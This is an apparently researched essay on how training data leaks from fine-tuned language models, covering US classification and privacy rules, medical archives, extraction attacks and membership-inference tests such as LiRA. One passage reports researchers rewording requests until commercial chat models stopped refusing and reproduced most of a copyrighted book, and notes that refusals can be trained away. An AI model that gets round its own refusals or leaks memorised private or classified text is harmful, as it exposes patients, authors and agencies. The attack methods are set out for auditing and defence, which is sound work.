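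The test for a model an agency buys is different from the test for one it fine-tunes, which depends on what data went in. Commercial models also train on information about Americans, but buying one does not generally count as collecting that information. Whether it does depends largely on whether the agency can get at the training data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and whether it has the authority and the intention to do so.

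Government lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman (2026) found that no revision had appeared in public. In November 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page still listed the guidance as interim, though its title now referred to "Foundation SI Models". The new wording reflects a September 2026 executive order that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The guidance had also remained interim after a presidential memo in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The listing doesn't show whether anything besides the title has changed.

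### Feldman's objection

Feldman interprets the guidance to mean that a fine-tuned model inherits the legal status of its training data, and argues that the inherited rules make no sense for weights. Feldman expects cautious government lawyers not to rely on the phrase "where applicable", though it could be read as giving agencies some freedom.

The test case is the Defense Department's guidelines, which allow intelligence staff to keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If a model inherits that limit, a single expired document could force staff to discard or retrain the model, because they can't reliably remove one file's influence from the weights.

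The rules on sharing are also hard to apply to a model. Staff may generally pass the information only to trained people who need it. Before they share a large volume, senior leaders must certify that a smaller amount wouldn't be enough, but staff can't share a smaller amount of a model. Feldman adds that every user would need clearance for the whole training set, which might run to millions of documents, even if the model never revealed any of them.

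Staff who search the stored information must keep each search narrow and justify it in writing. This requirement suits searches that retrieve records, but a prompt makes a model generate text. If the Privacy Act of 1974 applied to a model, it would also entitle people to see their own records and ask for corrections. That is hardly possible when the "record" is a tiny change to billions of weights.

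Feldman predicts that agencies will avoid fine-tuning because of these obligations. They would instead buy commercial models they can't inspect, or leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, which may not perform as well.

Feldman proposes a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the stricter obligations would not apply. An agency would have to demonstrate that its model had not memorised the data, try hard to make the model leak it, and filter personal information out of the model's answers. Compliance would then depend on what users see instead of what influenced the weights. In the longer term, Feldman wants the Attorney General's guidelines to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

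### Leaks without stored text

Feldman agrees with Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft that strict inheritance requires clearance for the entire training set. Feldman considers this result absurd, while Bhatt and colleagues have built a product around it.

Feldman is persuasive about searches and partial sharing, since neither idea fits a file of weights. But an administrator can restrict who uses a model without deciding whether a prompt is a search, so the rule on users is workable, if burdensome. One document's influence is hard to delete from a model, which makes the five-year limit hard to obey but is also a good reason to be careful about who receives the model.

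The safe harbour depends on showing that a model has not memorised its data, so the definition of "memorised" matters. A search for copied text would miss the paraphrased pay policies in the example from Bhatt and colleagues. It would also miss facts that a model has inferred, as in *Connecting the Dots*, and the traces that let Morris and colleagues recognise training passages they could not extract. An agency might show that its model never quotes a report and still release a model that reveals the date of an operation.

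A safe harbour would therefore have to cover facts and membership as well as exact wording. Filters are more promising for the personal details that concern Feldman than for most secrets, because phone numbers and names have recognisable forms, while a word like "dawn" looks the same whether or not it is secret. Filters also don't move with the weights, so Feldman's proposal makes most sense for a model that an agency keeps on its own network, the case Feldman mainly has in mind. It gives much less reason to hand the weights to someone else.

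The Microsoft principle ensures that a model is safe for people who may read all its training documents, but it doesn't show that the model is unsafe for everyone else. An agency that follows this strict inheritance rule will sometimes restrict a model that retains nothing sensitive, and it won't find out because the rule requires no tests.

### Hospital records and vendors' models

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, already applies the inheritance rule to models. It hosts MIMIC, a large collection of records from a Boston hospital with the patients' names and other identifiers removed. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to get the full data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) state that anyone who derives a model from the records should treat the model as containing sensitive information and, if they share it, do so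 on PhysioNet under the same agreement. European data protection authorities instead assess case by case whether a model is anonymous.

Under the rule, any researcher who qualifies and signs the agreement can use a model, but the inherited terms can suit a model poorly. PhysioNet's current licence doesn't mention models. It requires users to report the location of any information that might identify a patient, but a memorised name has no location in the weights that a user could report. The licence also limits the data to scientific research. If the diagnosis-coding model had trained on MIMIC and carried these terms, the second hospital could study it but not use it for routine work on its own patients' letters.

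Researchers can also breach the agreement by sending the records to somebody else's model. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running language models locally. Researchers who use an outside service must make sure that it doesn't store the records, and PhysioNet advises checking that the company won't train on the records or let its staff read them.

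The White House budget office, OMB, has a similar policy for government data. In memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB tells agencies to ensure that contracts permanently prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. The ban also covers the system's outputs, which is sensible because a model can learn facts from another model's answers. If an agency consents, the provision doesn't restrict who may use the resulting model. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, but exempts the intelligence agencies and AI that forms part of a national security system. It is therefore unlikely to govern the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data.

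### How to classify the weights

No public US rule appears to cover how an agency should classify weights trained on classified data. As of early December 2026, ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, listed no notices with titles about model weights. In its March notice on AI, ISOO distinguishes systems that may update their internal parameters in use from systems that stay fixed, but does not address how to classify those parameters. The Defense and Energy Departments may have their own rules, some of which could be classified.

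An official marking such a model must therefore reason from the general rules. If a file of weights counts under Executive Order 13526 as a new document made from classified sources, the model inherits the restrictions on everything it trained on. If the weights are classified only to the extent that they reveal classified information, the official needs evidence of what a recipient could recover, but there is no public standard for how much is enough.

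## Extraction attacks: recovering training text from a model's outputs

The most direct way to find out what a recipient could recover from a model is an extraction attack, in which a tester prompts the model and checks whether the output contains text from the training data. If the model prints a secret paragraph that it could not have worked out or learned elsewhere, the owner knows that the paragraph can leak. If the attack fails, the owner knows that this attack did not recover training text, but perhaps very little about whether a different attack would.

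The standard version, which researchers call discoverable extraction, works like the test by Liu and colleagues but uses longer passages. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, known as the prefix, and has it generate the next 50, always taking the most probable token. The passage counts as extracted if those 50 tokens match the original exactly. The tester repeats this with thousands of passages and reports the share extracted.

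This test needs the training data to supply the prefixes and check the answers, so the owner can run it but most recipients cannot. Having that data gives the tester an advantage over many real attackers, though perhaps a small one. Intelligence reports, discharge letters and source files tend to begin with standard headings that a recipient could guess, and a partner company may already hold part of a file. The test can also miss text that an attacker could recover with more attempts, because it uses only one prompt and one answer for each passage.

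### One answer or a thousand

Models in everyday use usually sample, choosing each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* how sampling can expose a passage that the standard test misses. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model with 12 billion weights, the first half of a training passage. The most probable token was correct for the next 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. The standard test uses the most probable token at each step, so its output departed from the passage there and was counted as a failure. When sampling picked the correct 37th token, the most probable token was correct at every step after it. A single sample reproduced the rest of the passage 16.2% of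 the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the passage. One sample then fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 0.001 and, as in the Pythia example, a wrong token outranks the right one at some point. The standard test will fail however often the tester repeats it, because it gives the same answer every time. Sampling eventually succeeds:

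| Samples | Chance that the passage appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, by feeding the whole passage into the model and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. For a 50-token continuation, a q of 0.001 means that the correct tokens have a typical probability of about 87%, which is very high for text the model supposedly does not retain. If every correct token had exactly that probability, the standard test would succeed, although an ordinary user would see the passage in only about one in a thousand answers. The standard test can therefore overstate what users see as well as understate it.

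Hayes and colleagues compared the standard test with repeated sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the emails in the standard test and would complete 9.04% with unlimited sampling. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The sampling method chose only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so another setting might raise the unlimited-sampling figures. The standard test also ranked two models wrongly. It extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

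### What a match has to beat

A model might complete a passage correctly even without the fine-tuning data, so the tester needs to run the same prompt on the base model and also test the fine-tuned model on similar passages that were not in its training data. The second comparison is needed because fine-tuning also improves a model's predictions of unseen reports. Success on the training passages is evidence of memorisation only if the rate is higher than on the unseen ones.

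Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* how much the second comparison can matter. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries written after the data was collected. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.5% of the older passages. It also completed about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than guessing. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the older passages and just one of the newer ones, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

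Memorization is harder to prove for short secrets. A 50-token match is strong evidence almost by itself, but a departure time or a codename is only a few tokens long, so the tester will need many comparison cases to show that the output wasn't just a guess.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test that works for a single passage. The tester computes q for the passage and for N matched passages from outside the training data, then calculates:

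p = (1 + number of outside passages with a q at least as high) / (N + 1)

If an agency compares a report with 999 outside reports and none scores as high, p is 0.001. A report the model had never seen would score that high only once in a thousand tests. An agency that tests 10,000 passages at this threshold should still expect about ten false alarms.

The outside passages have to resemble the inside ones in everything except whether the model was trained on them. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary system whose output doesn't depend on its training data. If the known training texts are books from before 2020 and the comparison texts are books from after 2023, an auditor can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, and may wrongly conclude that the system leaks. An agency that compared last year's reports with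 this year's would have the same problem, because new reports mention new places and people and are harder to complete whether or not the model has memorised the old ones.

The owner of a sensitive model can avoid this by setting aside a random selection of reports for comparison before fine-tuning. The selection has to exclude reports that other documents quote at length, because the quotations would put the same passages in the training data. Few owners can make up for skipping this step later, because reports that arrive after training are never a random selection.

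### Whole books from downloadable and commercial models

An average extraction rate can hide a document that a model has memorised from beginning to end. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several AI developers have used for training. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and computed the probability that the model, given the first half, would generate the second. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

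Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but the extracted passages covered nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, was extractable. In the same way, an agency that gives a single average for its thousand intelligence reports could miss one that the model had fully memorised.

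To check that these results were not due to chance, the researchers also ran the procedure on books published after Llama was trained. In one of these books, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Longer prompts extracted much more of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The extracted passages covered about 12.5% of the book with the usual 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Harry Potter required much less prompting. The only text from the book that the researchers gave Llama was the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line and the chapter numbers. Using a search method that keeps several candidate continuations at once, they got a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

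The standard test usually fails on commercial chat models, even when the text is in the weights, because their developers train them to answer users instead of continuing text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead gave four such models a short opening, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. They tested thirteen books in August and September 2025. Two models complied at once, and the other two refused until the researchers had reworded the request many times. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

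| Model | Refused at first | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from one run, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. A refusal is still weak evidence that a model has not retained a text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its weights may contain more of the book than the 4% recovered. A recipient who holds the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

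### How often fine-tuned models repeat their data

A typical intelligence report or discharge letter may appear in the training data once, unlike a famous novel, which has many copies online. Studies of fine-tuning are therefore a better guide for the owner of a sensitive model.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned three small base models for one pass on a million passages from each of six sources. They excluded passages that the base model could already complete. In the standard test, the fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights completed 0.015% of passages from general web pages, 2.6% from computer code and 4.6% from the Enron emails. The extractable share was thus about 300 times as high for the emails as for the web pages. Much of this difference comes from the many repeated and templated passages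 in emails and chat logs, and government reports may well be closer to emails than to web pages.

Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, larger models memorised more. The share of extractable passages grew in proportion to model size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. A model ten times as large would therefore have a share about 2.5 to 7 times as high, so an owner can't assume that a small version's test result holds for the large one.

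Borkar and colleagues also found that they could predict, before training a model, which passages it would memorise. Their program uses features such as how well the base model already predicts a passage and how much one training step on it improves the prediction. For Pythia, the 1% of web passages that the program ranked as riskiest contained 95% of those the model later memorised. An owner could remove such passages before training or concentrate the extraction tests on them. The method was much weaker on chat logs, where the riskiest 1% contained only 7% of the memorised passages.

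To measure the effect of repetition directly, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with one to two billion weights. Researchers call such planted records canaries. The attacker in these tests knew the text before the address or number and asked the model to fill in the rest. In one experiment the researchers used the same 50 canaries at every level of repetition and trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on them:

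| Copies of each canary in the training data | Share the model reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The models differed widely. In the main experiment, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the canaries that appeared ten times, while Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of those but 62% of the canaries that appeared 50 times. A rule such as "remove anything that appears more than five times" might therefore protect one model but not another. The test that found zero for single copies takes only the most probable answer, so it can miss text that a model has partly stored. Tan and colleagues' adapter, which stored part of a code it had seen once, would also have scored zero.

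The attack also gave the model an instruction in the same form as its training examples. A tester who used a different form might have recovered fewer canaries and concluded that the model was safer than it was.

### Patients' records

The same issue is harder to judge in medical models, because a medical model ought to reproduce some of what it has read. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared several medical models with their general-purpose base models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a document and checked whether its output contained any run of 30 tokens that matched the rest of the document. On clinical guidelines, the medical model Meditron 7B produced such a run 10.5% of the time, against 1.2% for its base model, Llama 2 7B. On MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital records, the figures were 15.3% for Me-LLaMA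 13B and 0.1% for Llama 2 7B. Me-LLaMA 13B is almost twice as large as Llama 2 7B, but size alone is unlikely to explain a 150-fold difference.

Much of the repeated text was harmless. When the researchers read 400 longer matches from the guidelines, 192 were the same disclaimer from one medical website. Others were drug instructions, which a doctor would want the model to memorize.

Their next experiment is closer to the case of the diagnosis-coding model. They fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. The models became more accurate but also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the category of identifying details that US law covers. The researchers also read 200 outputs themselves and found 98 further cases of possibly sensitive material, such as family relationships and details of treatment. A program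 that searches for names and phone numbers would miss these. A hospital repeating the test should also run the base model on the same prompts, because a date or a common surname can match by chance.

Li and colleagues also found that up to 87% of the content a model had memorised in a first round of medical training remained after fine-tuning on a new task. A hospital therefore can't count on later training on harmless data to remove patient data from a model.

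Some medical models read and generate sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests rather than prose. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, trained on the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, to find out how much an attacker would already have to know about a patient to learn something sensitive. They gave the model either basic facts such as age and sex or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, after removing any code directly related to the sensitive condition. Then they sampled many continuations and flagged the patient if more than 30% included a sensitive diagnosis.

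| What the attacker knows | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age and sex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

Of the 202 patients in the last cell, 72% had such a diagnosis. But a model can infer a correct answer from the prompt without having memorized it. The model predicted HIV for one patient whose record showed a very low count of a certain type of immune cell, and a good doctor might suspect the same. For a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, though the prompt contained almost no evidence of it. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further investigation. The clearest check would be whether a model trained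 without this patient makes the same prediction.

The generated records that most resembled real ones were mainly short lists of routine laboratory tests with normal results, so close copies were not necessarily the dangerous ones. A hospital that ranked leaks by similarity alone would put these records first and might overlook the patient with the falls.

### When nothing comes out

If an agency tries 3,000 prompts on its fine-tuned model and recovers no training text, the model may still retain some. If the true success rate for such prompts were r, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − r)^3000, which stays above 5% as long as r is below about 0.1%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If n prompts all fail and n is large, the limit is roughly 3/n.

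A recipient who makes a million queries of the same kind could therefore succeed up to about a thousand times. To be equally confident that a million queries would yield fewer than one success on average, the agency would need to run about three million trials with no successes.

The recipient would still have to recognise the successes among a million outputs. This is easy if the model keeps producing the same paragraph, since invented text varies more from one sample to the next, but harder if each success is a different passage. However, some secrets can be checked without the training data. As Hayes and colleagues point out, an attacker can find out whether a phone number or credit card number is real, and can test a password by trying it.

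The 3/n limit also assumes that the tester drew the prompts at random from the kind the recipient will use. Tests with 50-token openings give no limit for 800-token openings, and the results for *Beloved* show how much the two can differ. Direct questions are another kind of prompt, and new types of model allow more. Diffusion language models, for example, fill in gaps instead of writing from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes tests that use this ability, including attempts to recover a user's private prompt from the model's known response.

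Noor and colleagues also trained their four models with differential privacy, and none of 9,600 extraction attempts then succeeded. They warn against reading this as proof that extraction is impossible. Most of the attempts involved canaries with few copies, which are hard to extract anyway. The 80 canaries most at risk appeared 50 times each and were tested in three training runs per model, which gives 240 attempts per model and an upper limit of about 1.2% on the success rate. Even this limit is optimistic, because the three runs used the same canaries and so were not fully independent.

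Since the owner holds the weights and the documents, it can compute q for every passage in the fine-tuning data instead of just counting failures. A passage with a q of one in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 samples, but a million samples would almost certainly produce it, and the calculation would reveal it immediately. This removes the uncertainty of sampling, but only for the prompts tested.

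Such calculations reveal much memorised text that an attacker could not practically extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a newer book by the same author. About 68% of the older book consisted of passages to which the model gave a higher probability than to anything in the newer book apart from quotations, which is evidence that it had memorised them. But only 12% of the older book was likely to appear within 100,000 samples. Even at a thousand samples a second, the least probable passage counted as memorised would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

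These figures are reassuring if the owner keeps the model on its own server and limits queries, because no user will draw that many samples, but less so if the recipient gets the weights. Cooper and colleagues note in the book study that better search methods can often find a near-exact version of a passage in one attempt when ordinary sampling would take about a thousand.

A recipient can also extract training text by fine-tuning the model first. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from the model's earlier training, not from the new data. So a passage that a model no longer outputs may reappear after the recipient trains it on something else. Before handing over the weights,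 an owner should fine-tune a copy on unrelated text and run the extraction tests on that copy too.

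## Membership inference: testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The tester uses the probabilities the model computes to measure how well it predicts the record, then judges whether the model trained on it. These probabilities may show that a patient's discharge letter was in the training data even if the model never reproduces the letter. The test recovers no text, since the tester needs the record or a good guess at it, but it can still reveal something new, such as that a woman was a patient at an HIV clinic.

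The owner of a fine-tuned model usually knows which records went into it, and runs the test to find out how easily a recipient could tell. A security reviewer may instead use the test to check the owner's claim that the model never trained on a certain set of reports. The reviewer's task is much harder because the reviewer usually can't repeat the training with and without a record, as the owner can.

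### Why a low loss is not enough

The null hypothesis of the test is that the model was trained without the record, and the alternative is that it was trained with it. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of records outside the training data that it flags by mistake.

The simplest test flags every record with a low loss as training data. But loss also depends on how predictable the record is. A letter made up of standard phrases has a low loss even if the model never saw it, while a letter about a rare disease may have a high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports trying this test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of training and outside images. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of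 the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it should have flagged with the most confidence.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each record. It has five steps:

1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data, including the records to be tested, and draw many random subsets so that each record is in half of them.
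2. Train a comparison model on each subset, copying the target model's design and training method as closely as possible.
3. For each record, take the losses of the models that trained with it and fit a bell curve to them. Do the same for the models that trained without it.
4. Measure the target model's loss on the record and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
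5. Flag the record if this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the comparison models that trained on a certain report have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those that didn't have an average of 2.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target model's loss is 2.05. That is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second, so:

likelihood ratio = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e^3 ≈ 20

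A loss of 2.05 is thus about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the report as if it did not. At a loss of 2.15, the ratio would be 1 and the loss would be no evidence either way. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues replace the loss with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer, because these values follow a bell curve more closely.

To set the threshold, the tester computes the ratio for many records known to be outside the training data and picks a value that only, say, one in a thousand of them exceeds. The test uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same measurement detects more training records at a given false-positive rate.

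Training the comparison models takes most of the compute. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for most experiments, though the same set can be used to test every record. They also describe a version that needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the record, and measures how unusual the target model's loss would be among theirs. An attacker can train those models before knowing which record to test, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than with the full version. Attacking a fine-tuned model takes much less compute than attacking a pretrained one, because the attacker can start every comparison model from the same base model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

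### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but among 100,000 patients the first would expose 100 people and the second would expose nobody.

Real attacks differ in the same way. On a standard image task, one earlier attack was 76.9% accurate but found none of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another was only 54.5% accurate but found 4.7% of them at the same false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

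Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it has the same weakness as accuracy, since it averages over false-positive rates far too high for practical use.

### What one result proves

Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags a training record 50 times as often as an outside record, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the record was in the training data by 50. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951, because the test misses 95% of training records and passes 99.9% of the others. The conclusion also depends on how likely membership was before the test:

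| Belief before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 85% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 34% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.095% |

The third row describes an insurer that tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in a hospital's training data. The insurer can expect to flag five of those patients and about ten people who were not in the data, so about two out of three flags would be wrong. If a reviewer instead starts with a 50% estimate that a record was in the data, a positive result raises that estimate a lot, but a negative result barely changes it.

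Negative results are stronger evidence when the question is whether a whole set of records was in the training data. If 100 suspect reports were all in the training data and each had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of no flags would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Finding no flags would therefore be good evidence that the agency did not train on the whole set, but if only one of the reports had been in the training data, the test would still miss it 95% of the time.

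These calculations need accurate error rates, which outsiders may not have. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many evaluations set the threshold using the target model's own training records, which an outside attacker can't identify. When the researchers set the threshold using only the comparison models, the actual false-positive rates often missed their targets. If the rate in the example were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a positive result would multiply the odds by 10, and a belief of 10% would rise to 53% instead of 85%.

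Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the attack on models trained with different random seeds. At very low false-positive rates, the attack flagged mostly different records in each run, although rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. An owner who runs the attack once, deletes the flagged records and retrains can't assume that the remaining records are safe.

### Pretrained models are hard to test

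For years, membership tests on large language models did little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the models revealed nothing about membership or the tests were weak. LiRA seemed to need too much compute to try. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) settled the question for models of up to about a billion weights by pretraining more than 4,000 comparison models on web text.

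LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 when models made one pass through a dataset of the recommended size for the model. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. More passes through the data helped the attacker. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on half the data twice instead of all of it once, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The true-positive rate at the lowest false-positive rates did not rise with the AUC, and sometimes fell.

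Records used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, and longer records tended to be easier to detect than shorter ones. For many records, though, the test was close to random guessing, and its result could change with the random order of the training data.

Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 713 had been in the training data. None of the 713 was practical to extract, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So a positive membership test doesn't show that a recipient can recover the text.

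### Why fine-tuned models reveal more

Fine-tuning often creates the conditions that helped the attacker in these experiments. The dataset is small, the model may train on it several times, and it comes at the end of training, so little later material can overwrite what the model learned from it. The recipient may also have the base model and can use it to estimate, with little computation, how hard each record is to predict. If the base model has a loss of 4.0 on a letter and the fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.5, the drop of 1.5 is a better clue to whether the letter was in the fine-tuning data than the 2.5 alone.

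The drop in loss can also mislead, because fine-tuning on discharge letters improves the model's prediction of every discharge letter, including those it wasn't trained on. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with about three billion weights on 89,732 medical questions and answers, in two passes, and withheld other records for comparison. A test based only on the drop in loss had a respectable AUC of 0.76, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it flagged just 1.5% of the training records, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing.

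Their own method combines several measurements, including the loss on a record's least predictable words and comparisons with the base model. It learns how much weight to give each one from a small set of records whose status the auditor already knows. It then ranks every suspect record against a separate set of known outside records, using the same formula for p as the extraction test by Cooper and colleagues. It produced these results:

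| Data | Training stage | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.76 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.85 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.97 | 53.5% |

A positive result for a medical record multiplies the odds of membership by more than 50. The test also catches over half the training records, so a negative result is informative here too, lowering a 50% probability of membership to about 32%. But the educational text was no easier to detect at 1% false positives than the scientific papers, even though the model made ten passes over it. The three experiments used different models and kinds of text, so they don't show which difference mattered. An owner can't infer the risk from the number of passes and has to measure it on the actual model.

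Jebreel and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model made LiRA weaker, but this does not contradict the point above. Their comparison was with training on the same small dataset from scratch, and a model that starts with useful general knowledge can learn a small dataset with less memorisation. In their image and shopping-record classifiers, ordinary measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images, also weakened the attack without reducing accuracy. An owner has good reason to try such measures before anything more demanding.

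### Gradients in medical image models

A recipient with white-box access can compute gradients as well as losses. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, use gradients to test models that process images and text together. They reason that after training, the gradients for training examples are stable and point in similar directions, while those for new examples are more erratic. Their program computes the gradient for a suspect example, ignores the parts of the model that respond similarly to all inputs, and compares the rest with gradients from known training examples.

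Researchers fine-tuned a model with about two billion weights on 1,000 medical images with descriptions and withheld another 1,000 chosen at random. A test using only the loss was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. A test using gradients reached 0.80, and 0.88 on a seven-billion-weight version of the model. A hospital that tested only what a black-box user could measure would therefore have underestimated what it would disclose by sharing the weights.

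Even so, on the smaller model the gradient test flagged only 14.5% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive result multiplies the odds that a record was in the training data by 2.9. This raises a 50% probability to 74%, which falls short of proof that a particular patient's scan was in the data. The test also needs some known training examples, which a recipient may not have.

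The gradients can also reveal which image was paired with which text. In an experiment with everyday photographs, the researchers shuffled the captions among a model's training images, so the model had seen every image and caption but not in those combinations. The test distinguished true pairs from shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855. If this carries over to medical models, someone with a set of anonymous scans and a set of reports might be able to match them.

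### Testing a whole collection

A reviewer often wants to know whether an agency trained on a particular archive, and doesn't need to know whether it used each document. The reviewer can answer that question by combining weak evidence from many documents. Niu and colleagues compare the scores of documents in a suspect collection with the scores of known outside documents. They then shuffle the two groups together many times and count how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. If that rarely happens, the two groups probably differ.

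For the educational text, the tested collections contained 30 to 100 documents each. When half the documents had been in the training data, the test detected between 96.7% and 100% of the collections. When only a tenth had been, it detected between 9% and 26%, compared with a false positive rate of 5%.

Naming the documents is harder than detecting the collection. For this, Niu and colleagues use a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false entries on a list. The auditor sorts the documents by p, from lowest to highest, and looks for the longest list on which the last p is no more than:

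(position on the list / number of documents tested) × permitted share of false entries

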